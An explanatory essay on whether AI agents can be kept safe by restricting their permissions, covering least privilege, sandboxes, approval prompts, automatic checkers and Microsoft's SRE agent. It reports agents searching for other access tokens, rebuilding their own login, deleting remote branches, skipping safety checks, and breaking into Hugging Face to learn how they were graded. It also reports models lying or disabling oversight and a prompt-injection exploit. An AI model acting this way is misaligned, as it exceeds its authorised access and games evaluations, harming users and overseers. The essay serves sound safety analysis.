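# Whether capable AI agents can be made safe by restricting their permissions

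## What an agent's permissions are and how they are restricted

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. When asked to fix a bug or organize a mailbox, for example, it searches files, runs commands, opens web pages and sends messages until it finishes the task or abandons it. Its permissions are the operations it may perform on particular resources, such as reading one folder or writing to one code repository. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how broad its permissions should be, which is difficult because the permissions that let it do useful work also let it do damage.

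### How a tool call works

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a programmer supplies a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the required format of its inputs, and writes a program that checks the model's output for tool requests. A request gives a tool's name and some arguments in a fixed format. When the program finds one, it runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then continues, often with another request. The loop usually ends when the model produces an answer instead of a request.

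Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own". The model receives a description of each tool and the results it returns, but never the code that produces them. Anthropic's servers run a few tools, such as web search, but these too run as ordinary software outside the model.

Other software can always refuse an agent's request before the operation happens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) organizes its review of the field around that point of refusal. It defines a tool call as any request from a model that causes an outside system to read, write, compute or transmit something. Including reads makes sense because a stranger can leave instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as an email inbox.

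### What an agent can do and what it may do

A model's capability, meaning what it is able to do, is separate from its permissions. A model may be able to write the command that wipes a database but have no access to any database. A much weaker model with an administrator's password can wipe one by accident. Training changes a model's capability, but somebody can change its permissions in an afternoon through settings and passwords, without changing the model.

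An agent can often do more than anyone meant to allow. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority as every operation on every resource that the agent can cause at a given moment, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder use the permissions attached to it. An agent that finds a forgotten key in a configuration file therefore gains authority that nobody decided to give it.

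Parkinson and colleagues use the running example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where programmers store code in repositories and discuss bugs in threads called issues. The user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which requires two read-only tools and access to that repository. The assistant connects through the GitHub MCP server, GitHub's program for giving agents tools to use on the site (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for such connections). If the user logs in with the older "classic" kind of access token and grants it the broad "repo" scope, the assistant gets roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and they work on every repository the user can access. Parkinson and colleagues took these counts from the version of the server released in August 2026. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the scope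 allows reading and writing code in public and private repositories, and also gives access to the projects, invitations and team memberships of the user's organisations.

GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends narrower, "fine-grained" tokens, which a user can limit to chosen repositories and to read access, though every such token can also read public repositories. GitHub lists jobs these tokens cannot yet do, including contributing to a public project the user does not belong to and working across several organisations at once. A token restricted to what the summary needs could also block later requests that the classic token would have allowed, such as fixing a failing build, which requires writing code, or working in a different repository.

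### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The broad token violates the principle of least privilege. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program with few privileges can do little damage when it errs. The principle also leaves fewer programs to examine when someone suspects misuse.

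Least privilege was one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper, and three of the others apply directly to agents. Complete mediation means checking every access to every object. Fail-safe defaults means starting from no access and adding what is needed, so that a mistake tends to result in access being refused. Psychological acceptability means making protection easy enough that people routinely apply it correctly. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight as warnings, not absolute rules, and considered a violation a sign of possible trouble that deserved a careful look.

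To apply least privilege, someone has to know what the job is. A phone app's developer lists the permissions it uses, and a reviewer can read the code to see whether the app needs them. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent comes with neither a list of permissions nor code for the task that a reviewer could read beforehand. The user types a sentence, and the agent determines the steps as it works.

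Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting site, that the work is done. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but have no access to anything else in the user's session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. Erasing the agent's working context and deriving new permissions from scratch is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned so far. Keeping the context means deriving the new permissions while it contains untrusted text from the web page. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

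Even a program with well-chosen permissions can misuse them on someone else's behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given a compiler permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

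Every component had worked as designed. The compiler had both its own permission and the customer's, but no way to indicate which one a given write relied on. Security engineers have since called this the confused deputy problem.

A compiler permitted to write only to its statistics file could not have damaged the billing file. But as Hardy notes in passing, the customer could then have named the statistics file as the output file and ruined that instead. Least privilege therefore limits what a deputy can misuse but does not by itself prevent misuse. Hardy's remedy was to tie authority to each request. The customer gives the compiler an unforgeable token that both identifies the output file and permits writing to it, and the compiler uses that token for the debugging output and a separate one for its statistics.

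Agents are often vulnerable to the confused deputy problem, in which a program is tricked into misusing its authority for someone who lacks it. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of this problem, because instructions hidden in material an agent reads can lead it to misuse the user's authority. For example, anyone can post an issue on a public GitHub repository, and the owner's agent reads it while holding the owner's access token. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), a demonstration by the security vendor Invariant Labs, an agent asked only to look at a public repository's open issues published the owner's private data. Parkinson and colleagues observe that a fine-grained token with read access to only that repository would have prevented this.

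### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about its coding agent, distinguishes four causes, including prompt injection.

The post first describes overeager behaviour, in which an agent works towards the user's goal but goes further than the user authorised. Its examples come from Anthropic's internal incident log. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. Another, asked to "clean up old branches", issued a command to delete branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. Anthropic considers this behaviour tricky to catch because each step resembles sensible problem-solving.

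An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far an action reaches, as when it treats a shared resource as a test copy or takes someone else's branch for its own. In prompt injection, an attacker redirects the agent. The remaining cause is a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote at the time that it did not see this in practice, though it tested each new model for it.

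A permission limit has the advantage of blocking an action whatever the agent's reason for attempting it. An agent that cannot delete remote branches will not delete them, whether because it is overeager, has misread the request, is following an attacker's instructions or is pursuing its own goals. The cause matters when a safeguard depends on the agent's cooperation, since a hijacked or misaligned agent may not cooperate.

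### The kinds of restriction

A UT Austin lecture on agent permissions reduces the subject to what the agent can access and when it must ask. Tool lists, credentials and sandboxes determine what it can access, while approval prompts and automatic checks determine which actions must wait for a decision.

The simplest restriction is to give the agent fewer tools. GitHub (2025) lets users enable individual tools, so the summarising assistant could have a tool for reading issues and little else. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, a rule against a whole tool hides it from the model, while a narrower rule, such as one against file-deletion commands, leaves the tool in place and blocks the matching calls. A short tool list helps only if each tool is narrow. A shell runs any command it receives, so an agent with a shell and access to both the network and the broad GitHub token could contact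 GitHub without using the official tools.

A narrower credential closes that route because the service itself enforces the limit. For example, GitHub rejects a write request made with a read-only token, no matter which tool sent it.

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach, usually with the operating system enforcing the limits. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, permission rules alone leave a gap because they act inside the application, before a tool runs. A running shell command can start other programs, such as Python or git, and the rules for the built-in file tools do not automatically cover those programs' access to the same files. Anthropic says that if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a component is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs the commands without it. An administrator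 can change a setting to make it refuse instead, but the default behavior is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default.

Approval prompts require a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code uses rules that deny an action, ask the user about it, or allow it. It checks them in that order, so a deny rule always takes precedence. Simple read-only commands run without a prompt. The software makes the agent wait for an answer, but the protection then depends on how carefully the person reviews the request.

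In an automatic check, software makes that decision instead of the person. Claude Code's auto mode allows harmless reads and edits inside the project, and sends most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to a second model that judges whether the user authorised them. This checker receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that its rationalisations cannot influence the decision, and removes tool outputs because they could contain injected instructions. The checker still allows some dangerous actions and blocks some harmless ones.

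All five restrictions operate outside the agent's model. Two other common safeguards rely on the model itself to follow them. These are written instructions, such as "never push to the main branch", and rules that developers train into the model. Anthropic notes that instructions shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows. Christodorescu and colleagues write that training a model never to do something offers a statistical guarantee, which holds with a probability that depends on the input and its context. If a model refuses correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the 1 per cent of cases where it fails, whereas the limits set by a token's scope are not probabilistic.

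Automatic checks fall between the two. The agent cannot simply ignore the checker, but the checker is itself a model and its verdicts are statistical. Auto mode combines safeguards that depend on the agent's cooperation with others that do not. When a scanner suspects injected instructions in a tool's output, it adds a warning to the agent's context, which works only if the agent heeds it. When the checker blocks an action, the block holds regardless, but the agent is also told not to look for a way around it, and it may not comply. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls for a human, whether or not the agent cooperates.

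Enforcement outside the model also has to cover every way the agent can act. Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme in which agents borrow extra permissions for short periods. Its guarantees depend on everything the agent can do passing through the component that issues credentials, which they call their most demanding assumption. The assumption fails if keys are stored inside tools or if a tool server keeps tokens after use.

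### Two senses of "safe" and two questions

People call a restricted agent safe when the restriction prevents a harm, or when it limits a harm that can still happen. With a token that can only read a single private repository, the assistant cannot use GitHub to delete code or to open the user's other private repositories. It may still write a misleading summary, and if it has any way to send data out, it may leak the repository it can read. Parkinson and colleagues propose capping how much extra authority an agent holds and for how long, but they say this "limits exposure rather than harm", since a disclosure can take seconds. For irreversible misuse, they recommend forbidding the permission outright or requiring approval for each use. A limited loss may be tolerable on a hobby project but not with a hospital's records, so calling an agent safe means little without specifying the harm and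 whether the restriction prevents it or only limits it.

A more capable agent might need looser permissions and weaker security to be useful, for either of two reasons. The permissions required for a fixed task might grow as the agent becomes more capable. Or they might stay the same, or even shrink, while people give capable agents broader and less predictable tasks that require more access. Summarizing GitHub issues takes two read-only tools however capable the assistant is, but no similarly short list of tools would cover an instruction to "look after my projects".

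The second question is whether training a model for a single domain can make an agent useful in high-stakes work while its permissions stay tight, and leave a risk that the people exposed to it could reasonably accept. Risk here includes both the likelihood of harm and its size. Developers can specialise a model in this way after its first large-scale training, either by fine-tuning it on worked examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results.

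## The case that narrow permissions are enough

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argued in mid-2025 in *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard* that agents can become far more capable without people giving them much more power. He would rather people "just not cede that much power to AI agents". Agents would do routine work under supervision, and people would keep making the higher-level decisions. People debating AI safety tend to assume instead that agents will be given ever more authority, and then ask how to make them trustworthy enough to hold it.

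### Delegating to people nobody fully trusts

Delegating work has long carried the risk that the worker will pursue their own goals at the employer's expense. Societies have developed many ways to monitor and supervise workers. These methods have costs and sometimes fail, but they work well enough that most of us are comfortable hiring others. Lee expects many of them to work on AI agents too, and a few to work better on agents than on people.

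Lee applies the same reasoning to agents that deceive. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that several leading models would sometimes lie or try to disable their oversight when researchers gave them conflicting goals, such as protecting the environment and maximising short-term profit. Lee accepts the result but argues that executives also make self-interested decisions, and that organisations already have ways to limit the damage. Most of these work without anyone knowing in advance who is dishonest, just as a permission limit works whatever the agent's reason for acting.

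Management research is a little less reassuring than the analogy. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Cullen and Brennan, which separates control, monitoring and oversight and finds that a company's board of directors cannot achieve all three. Lee's argument can still hold, since a company also has managers and auditors. But supervising an agent like an employee involves several jobs, and somebody has to do each of them.

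### One sandbox per task

Lee reached this view partly by testing Claude Code, which asked for approval before running potentially harmful commands. Lee often did not understand what a command was for, got tired of approving them, and eventually gave blanket permission for many common ones. Restricting the agent to the files in its working directory seemed more useful, because it made letting the agent edit those files without asking relatively safe. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules went further and ran each instance of the agent on its own virtual machine in the cloud. The user then did not need to approve individual steps, because the agent could not affect anything outside that machine.

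Lee presents this as least privilege, which companies already apply to staff. A new employee gets a key to one office and a login that opens some of the company's documents. Companies cannot be very strict about it, because an employee does many tasks in a week and nobody can predict which files each task will require. An agent is easier to restrict because its owner can make a separate copy for every task and put each copy in a sandbox holding only what that task needs. Lee writes that in most cases the sandbox would contain no real user data.

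Narrow permissions are easier to maintain for AI agents than for employees, because a company can start a new copy of an agent for each job. Suppose an accountant reconciles invoices on Monday and covers for a colleague in payroll on Thursday. The company could grant payroll access for Thursday only, but someone would have to handle the requests, and the accountant would sit idle whenever approval was slow. So the company grants access to both systems and leaves it in place. With agents, it can give one copy the invoices and another the payroll file, then delete both afterwards. If a copy lacks a file it needs, someone can start another with the file added, which uses some computing time. Deleted copies also retain no passwords or salary data.

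Separate copies can also avoid the difficulty that Christodorescu and colleagues raised about changing an agent's permissions partway through its work. A copy that summarises GitHub issues reads text that strangers wrote. If the user then wants a bug fixed, a second copy that has read none of that text can start with write access. But the second copy also lacks what the first one learned, and any notes the user passes on could contain a stranger's instructions.

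Somebody still has to know what access each task needs. That is fairly easy for a bug in one repository and much harder for a service outage, whose cause could be anywhere in a company's systems. It is harder still for long tasks. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, to find out how the evaluation graded them. *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that the computer engineer Daniel Alabi faulted OpenAI for relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. Alabi argued that a long task can create new risk as it runs, and that each change should prompt a review of the agent's tools and of whether the task should continue. Using a new sandbox for every task provides such a review only if the tasks are short.

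### Proposal, review, execution

Bad work does little harm inside the sandbox, and the risk comes when people put it to use. When the agent finishes, the user looks at the result and, if it is no good, deletes that copy and tries again with a different prompt.

For code, Lee points to the checks that many companies already run on human programmers' work. A version control system records every change, so the company can reverse harmful ones. Automated tests reject some buggy code, and an experienced developer reads the proposed change and can refuse it. The company may then release it to one per cent of users before everyone else gets it. The amount of checking depends on how serious a mistake would be. A video game startup might skip formal review, while a large hospital system might spend months testing an update. Lee expects agents to make thorough checking cheaper, since they can write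 tests and try out the software as a user would. Programmers would also have more time to review code if agents wrote more of the routine code.

Lee finds the same pattern outside software, where someone writes a proposal and other people review it before anyone carries it out. Architects and engineers draw up detailed plans before a company builds a factory. A lawyer shows an important motion to colleagues and the client before filing it, and a medical scientist submits a study to a review board before enrolling anyone. Agents might write most of the proposals and help review them, but Lee expects the people responsible for each decision to keep demanding a document they can understand.

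Lee gives two reasons to think that this review would still be worth having if the agent were better at the work than its reviewers. The first is that plans are usually carried out at the speed of the physical world. If an agent can design a factory in five minutes and construction takes a year, a week of review hardly delays the opening. Lee also relies on this point when doubting that competition will force companies to abandon review. The second is that reviewers know things the agent does not. A chief executive may see the blueprint and realise that her instructions left out an important goal, and a contractor may know something from an unrecorded private conversation.

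Lee's proposal has a person review the agent's work once per task instead of approving each risky step. With approval prompts, a more capable agent that takes more steps causes more interruptions. In a sandbox, it can run hundreds of commands and hand over one finished change, so extra steps don't require extra reviews. This is the best reason to think that greater capability need not mean looser permissions, although the finished change may be longer and harder to read.

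### Control between alignment and constant approval

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position from a wider argument. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. They accept that capability will probably keep increasing, but propose to prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence mostly doubt that this is possible and work instead on making powerful systems benevolent.

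Narayanan and Kapoor think discussions of control focus too much on two extremes. One is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the model while it runs. The other requires a person to approve every action. They expect this requirement to remove most of the benefit of automation, so the person either approves actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor.

Between these extremes they list many methods, most borrowed from other fields. Auditors can test a system before its release and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software can watch it run and alert a person when it behaves unexpectedly. A fail-safe puts a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and a circuit breaker stops a system when some measure crosses a preset threshold. Stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part. An agent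 that issues refunds could have one that halts it when the day's refunds pass a set total. Designers can also make an agent's changes reversible, so that a person who notices a mistake late can still undo it. They also list least privilege.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on the model's judgement, because whether an action is harmful often depends on facts the model cannot see. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or phishing. To judge well, the model would need to know a great deal about the user, perhaps through extensive access to personal information. They object that this access would violate least privilege and create a new store of data for attackers to steal. They would put most of the protection elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They still credit alignment with reducing harmful outputs.

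The same trade-off arises with honest users. The Claude agent that Anthropic's staff asked to "clean up old branches" could have judged the request better if it had had access to the team's messages about which branches still mattered. Denying it permission to delete remote branches requires no such access, though it also blocks deletions that somebody wants.

### Work that a person can check before it takes effect

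The argument is most convincing for tasks whose only product has no effect until a person uses it, such as a software patch, a blueprint, a draft motion or a summary of GitHub issues. Other tasks have effects while the agent is working. A customer service agent's replies reach customers before anyone reads the transcript, and an agent repairing a live server changes it with each command.

Some tasks produce work that a person can check, but also involve outside actions that take effect before the check. A research assistant, for example, sends search terms and web requests to outside servers while preparing a report. If it also holds confidential files, it can leak their contents in a web address before anyone can review the report. Lee's sandbox therefore has to cut off the network, restrict it to a few trusted addresses, or contain no sensitive data.

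In many tasks, an agent can propose actions instead of taking them. An email agent, for example, can save drafts for its user to send. This works well for a few important messages a day, but with hundreds of trivial ones, sending each draft becomes another approval prompt that the user is tempted to click through.

Some decisions cannot wait for human approval. In the discussion under Lee's article at Understanding AI, one reader wrote that nobody wants a bodyguard whose decisions need sign-off, least of all when the attacker's AI has no such delay. Someone defending the article conceded that combat is one of the harder cases and expected militaries to give automated systems some authority, with bad consequences. This person expected commanders to keep strategic decisions, such as how many drones to send, as distinct from tactical ones, such as when a drone fires at its assigned target. Narayanan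 and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. Another reader offered Waymo's self-driving cars as a favourable example, since they make decisions in fractions of a second and have so far been safer than human drivers.

Waymo tests its system first and then lets the car drive without anyone reviewing each turn, so safety depends on whether the tests resembled what the system meets later. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a case where the tests did not resemble real use. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors an overwhelming number of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its validation results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made. Narayanan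 and Kapoor use this case to explain why hospitals and other high-stakes users adopt AI slowly, but it also shows that a check before release can pass a system that does not work.

In these cases, safety relies more on limiting damage. How well those limits work depends on whether someone can undo the agent's action. A person can restore an edited document from an earlier version but can't recall a medical record once the agent has sent it to a stranger.

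### What the view assumes about review

Even when a patch waits for review, safety depends heavily on the reviewer. The sandbox limits the agent while it writes the code, but once deployed, the code runs outside the sandbox with the permissions of the company's own systems, which may include access to every customer's records. If the agent has put something harmful in the patch, by mistake or by following instructions in an attacker's text, only the tests and the reviewer can stop it from being deployed. Version control can restore the old code afterwards, but it can't recover data that the new code has already sent out.

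The reviewer must therefore understand the work. One of Lee's readers argued that agents may well produce strategies people have trouble following, and that people would then have to trust those strategies blindly or give up their benefits. Lee says decision-makers will reject that choice and insist on proposals they can read. They may well insist, but if the agent also writes the readable explanation, somebody has to check that it matches the work.

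Reviewers must also be willing to say no. Another reader objected that people often defer to experts, and will defer to a machine that their managers call superhuman. Some lawyers had already filed AI-written briefs without checking them. The reply was that some of those lawyers got into serious trouble, and the profession learned to check. Such habits can correct themselves this way, but only if someone discovers the error and penalizes the person responsible. A judge and an opposing lawyer both read a legal brief looking for faults, but much office work has no such reader.

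Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Review also depends on this prediction being right. Lee does not really believe in superintelligence, and the argument is not meant for a reviewer who faces a superintelligent system.

Reviewers also need enough time. According to One Useful Thing's *agency and agents*, an August 2026 essay, AI companies want agents that run for long periods without human intervention. Reviewing a week-long project at the end is much more work than reviewing a bug fix, and a company that bought the agent to save labour has a reason to skimp on the review.

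Above all, the view assumes that organisations will set up the sandboxes and do the reviewing. Lee concedes that some won't. Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their minds on this point but kept their overall framework. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restated their thesis in September 2025. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan still called the framework correct unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

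The break-in at Hugging Face became public that same month. Many security practitioners saw it as a failure of ordinary precautions. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* drew lessons that would also apply to a human intruder, including isolating whatever runs code and monitoring the credentials that can turn limited access into a breach. It identified the attacker's speed and autonomy as the new elements.

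In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan agreed that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they denied that thirty-year-old security practice is enough, and wrote that controlling AI agents "is not a solved problem". Companies may need to invest in better methods to stop more capable agents. They also admitted that they had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions" and had paid too little attention to what can go wrong while a company is still developing and testing a model.

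Kapoor and Narayanan still expect an extra dollar to do more good if spent on control than on alignment, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up. In their first essay, they called for regulation to reinforce market pressure, but predicted that market pressure would be the main reason companies controlled their AI, because poorly controlled AI would make too many errors to be good business. They no longer expect companies to manage this unprompted. OpenAI knows more about agents than almost any of its customers, and it still left out precautions that would have worked. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make AI companies liable for what their agents do and to set standards for how those companies govern themselves.

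## The case that useful agents need broad permissions

Lee's plan of one sandbox per task works when somebody can say in advance what the task needs. Engineers who run agents on live systems reply that nobody can do this for much of the most valuable work. But people who say that better agents need broader permissions may mean different things. They may mean that a tightly restricted agent can't be very capable, or that useful work requires access, since nobody can repair a server without changing it. They may also mean that competition will push owners to grant access, needed or not, because their rivals will.

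A model keeps its skills when its owner takes away a password, but it cannot repair a broken server without logging in. The arguments about useful work and competition therefore deserve more attention than the claim that capability itself requires access.

### Needs that emerge during the work

An agent is valuable because it can choose its steps as it works. Surapani and colleagues observe that this flexibility tempts developers to give the agent a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

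Microsoft's engineers have made the fullest practical case for flexibility in describing Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in services on the company's cloud. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running. In one investigation, the agent compared a drop in performance with the history of recent releases and traced it to a code change that had broken caching by reordering the text of prompts. It then submitted one fix for the code and another for the alert. The agent could not have done this three months earlier. The engineers credit the improvement to letting it discover context during an investigation, rather than to better playbooks, the written procedures for known faults. Someone could list the permissions a playbook requires by reading its steps, which isn't possible for an open-ended investigation.

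Models are not yet good at writing the list of permissions themselves. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (Tu and Tu, 2026) describes AuthBench, a test by Yan and colleagues of whether models can work out which permissions a coding task will need before it runs. Leading models left out access that the task required and granted access that it did not. According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), some of the surplus access was sensitive, and Yan and colleagues concluded that the problem is not simply too much caution or too much permissiveness. A stricter model would grant less surplus access but would probably omit more of what the task needs. This is a good reason to let permissions change during a task, but not to make them broad from the start, since the models were already granting too much.

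### What Microsoft's engineers changed

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft write that they learned from a year in production that restriction is "only half the answer". They use narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and human approval, but argue that a person who must approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. They want to make many more actions safe enough to run without approval.

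Four incidents shaped their design, and none involved an attacker. In an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to its files. Another time, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images, so it uploaded the test image to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.

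In both cases the agent lacked something the task needed and found a substitute outside the intended controls. This partly supports the practitioners' complaint, because giving the agent few tools but an open network had encouraged a workaround. It also shows that the network was too open.

The agent also came across a customer's credential in a code repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in its memory, along with a reminder to leave it alone. In the last incident, the agent was told to run five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines. The logging service failed after the third check, and the agent relied on its memory of an earlier case and shut a machine down anyway. Least privilege could not have prevented this, because the agent's job required permission to shut machines down.

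Mehta and Agarwal responded by moving the controls to places the agent cannot reach. The agent's commands now run in its own small virtual machine, where it can install software and start any program. The software that sets its permissions runs elsewhere, and a boundary outside the machine blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them. Tools inside the machine hold only placeholders for credentials. A proxy at the boundary checks each request, then exchanges the placeholder for a real, short-lived credential. Each placeholder works once, for one operation at one destination, so a placeholder for pushing code to one repository cannot be used for another.

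Because a team shares the agent, the role of the person asking determines which tools, memories and credentials it can use. Otherwise a junior user could get the agent to do things that user isn't authorized to do, which would make the agent a confused deputy.

The least settled part of the design is which changes the agent may make without human approval. Currently, it can read without approval, needs approval for any change, and cannot delete. The team is building a separate guard that would evaluate each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The agent might then need no approval to restart a test machine that has clearly stopped responding, but it would still need approval to shut down a critical machine because a log is missing.

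So the agent could act more freely inside its virtual machine, but it had less authority outside than an ordinary access token would give it. Mehta and Agarwal's experience supports fewer approval prompts more than it supports broader permissions, and after a year they still require approval for every change to production. They give no figures for how often the agent errs or how much more it now does unattended. They expect to let better models do more unattended, but they don't expect the mistakes that remain to be any less damaging.

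Customers may not get the strict version automatically. An undated page of Microsoft's documentation, which may predate the redesign, lists unrestricted network access as the agent's default. It describes that setting as suitable for short-term testing without sensitive data and recommends a controlled virtual network for production.

### Why serving many tasks widens a standing grant

A standing grant is a set of permissions that an agent keeps from task to task. Parkinson and colleagues note that a standing grant broad enough for every task an agent supports will often exceed what any one task requires. The excess grows quickly, as simple arithmetic shows.

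Let task i need the set of permissions Rᵢ. If an agent serves n tasks under one standing grant G, then G must contain the union of all those sets:

G ⊇ R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ … ∪ Rₙ

Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and each needs one permission that all ten share, such as reading the staff directory, and two that no other task needs. A grant covering all ten tasks must include 1 + (10 × 2) = 21 permissions. Any single task uses 3 of them, leaving 18 unused and available for misuse. With n tasks, the grant includes 1 + 2n permissions, of which 2(n − 1) are unused during any one task. For a hundred tasks, that is 198 unused permissions.

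An agent's capability affects the formula only indirectly, because people give a better agent more kinds of work, which raises n. If the owner instead issues a separate grant for each task, the excess in this example is zero no matter how many tasks there are.

Counting permissions one at a time understates the problem, because some are dangerous only together. Parkinson and colleagues cite the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send messages out, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The 21 permissions in the example form 210 possible pairs. The ten tasks together need only 30 of those pairs, so the grant allows 180 that no task needs.

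Real tasks show a similar pattern. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (*Permission Denied*, 2026) checked which internet domains the reference solutions to 89 programming tasks depended on. Only 36 tasks needed any, but together they needed 30 different domains. One fixed set of permissions for all 89 tasks would therefore allow access to all 30 domains, even during the 53 tasks that need none.

For their strictest test, Davidovich and colleagues instead used a general-purpose list of 205 allowed domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. It included nearly 200 domains that no reference solution used and lacked 21 of the 30 that the solutions did use. Even so, the blocked domains by themselves made only one task impossible. For example, an agent that could not reach CRAN, the usual archive of packages for the statistical language R, could install the same packages from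 another site on the list.

The permissions a task needs therefore depend on how the agent does it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an agent may hold only the permissions its plan requires and still hold too many, because a less intrusive plan would have done the job. The set Rᵢ should come from the least intrusive plan that meets the required quality. A more capable agent may know more ways to do a job, including some that need less access, though it will not necessarily choose them.

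Granting permissions separately for each task is also more practical for agents than for employees. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out a set of permissions from it when assigning the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity.

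### Excess permissions before agents

Over-permissioning was normal well before today's agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions, which found that accounts belonging to people and programs used just 1 per cent of the permissions they held. Microsoft publicised the report in a post announcing new features for its identity-management product, so it had an interest in the problem looking large. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2022 study in which Koishybayev and colleagues judged 99.8 per cent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that build, test or publish code automatically) to be over-privileged.

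Both figures suggest that the need to cover many tasks only partly explains why grants are so broad. An account that uses 1 per cent of its permissions has about a hundred times as many as it uses for all its tasks combined. Some of the unused permissions may be there for emergencies, but probably not most of them. People grant more than the work requires even when the work is predictable, as with a workflow, which is a fixed script whose needs somebody could have listed by reading it.

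Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on least privilege for agents describes how agents end up with broad permissions. A team gives an agent a "Reader" role because its first job only requires read access. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants broader permissions than the new job needs because redesigning the role would take longer. Other teams give an agent an owner or administrator role to get a pilot project moving and never narrow it. An agent's permissions can therefore grow without any improvement in its model.

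Parkinson has argued that excess permissions persist because most people who hold them never use them. An employee with access to the payroll file but no interest in it does no harm, whereas an agent using that employee's login can read the file as soon as an injected instruction tells it to. Excess permissions that companies have long tolerated therefore become more dangerous when agents inherit them.

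### When a single task needs wide access

Separate grants do not help when a single task is broad, although some broad tasks divide easily. For example, Microsoft suggests using Azure SRE Agent to tighten security settings across dozens of storage accounts. A company could give that job to dozens of copies of the agent, each with access to one account.

The permissions for repairing a failing production system are harder to divide because nobody yet knows where the fault is. Suppose there are ten possible causes, and the repair for each needs two permissions of its own and one that all the repairs share. A grant issued before the diagnosis must cover all ten repairs, so even this single task requires 21 permissions, although the eventual repair will use only 3.

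Letting the agent read widely and granting it only the few changes it needs removes much of this excess, and Azure SRE Agent's current rule works roughly this way. But wide reading carries risks, as the customer's credential showed, and each change has to wait for a person while the service is down. According to Microsoft's product page, an investigation might take five minutes and the fix another ten, as an engineer finds the right screen, clicks through the confirmations and verifies the result. If the agent can only diagnose, an engineer who may have just woken up still has to do the longer part.

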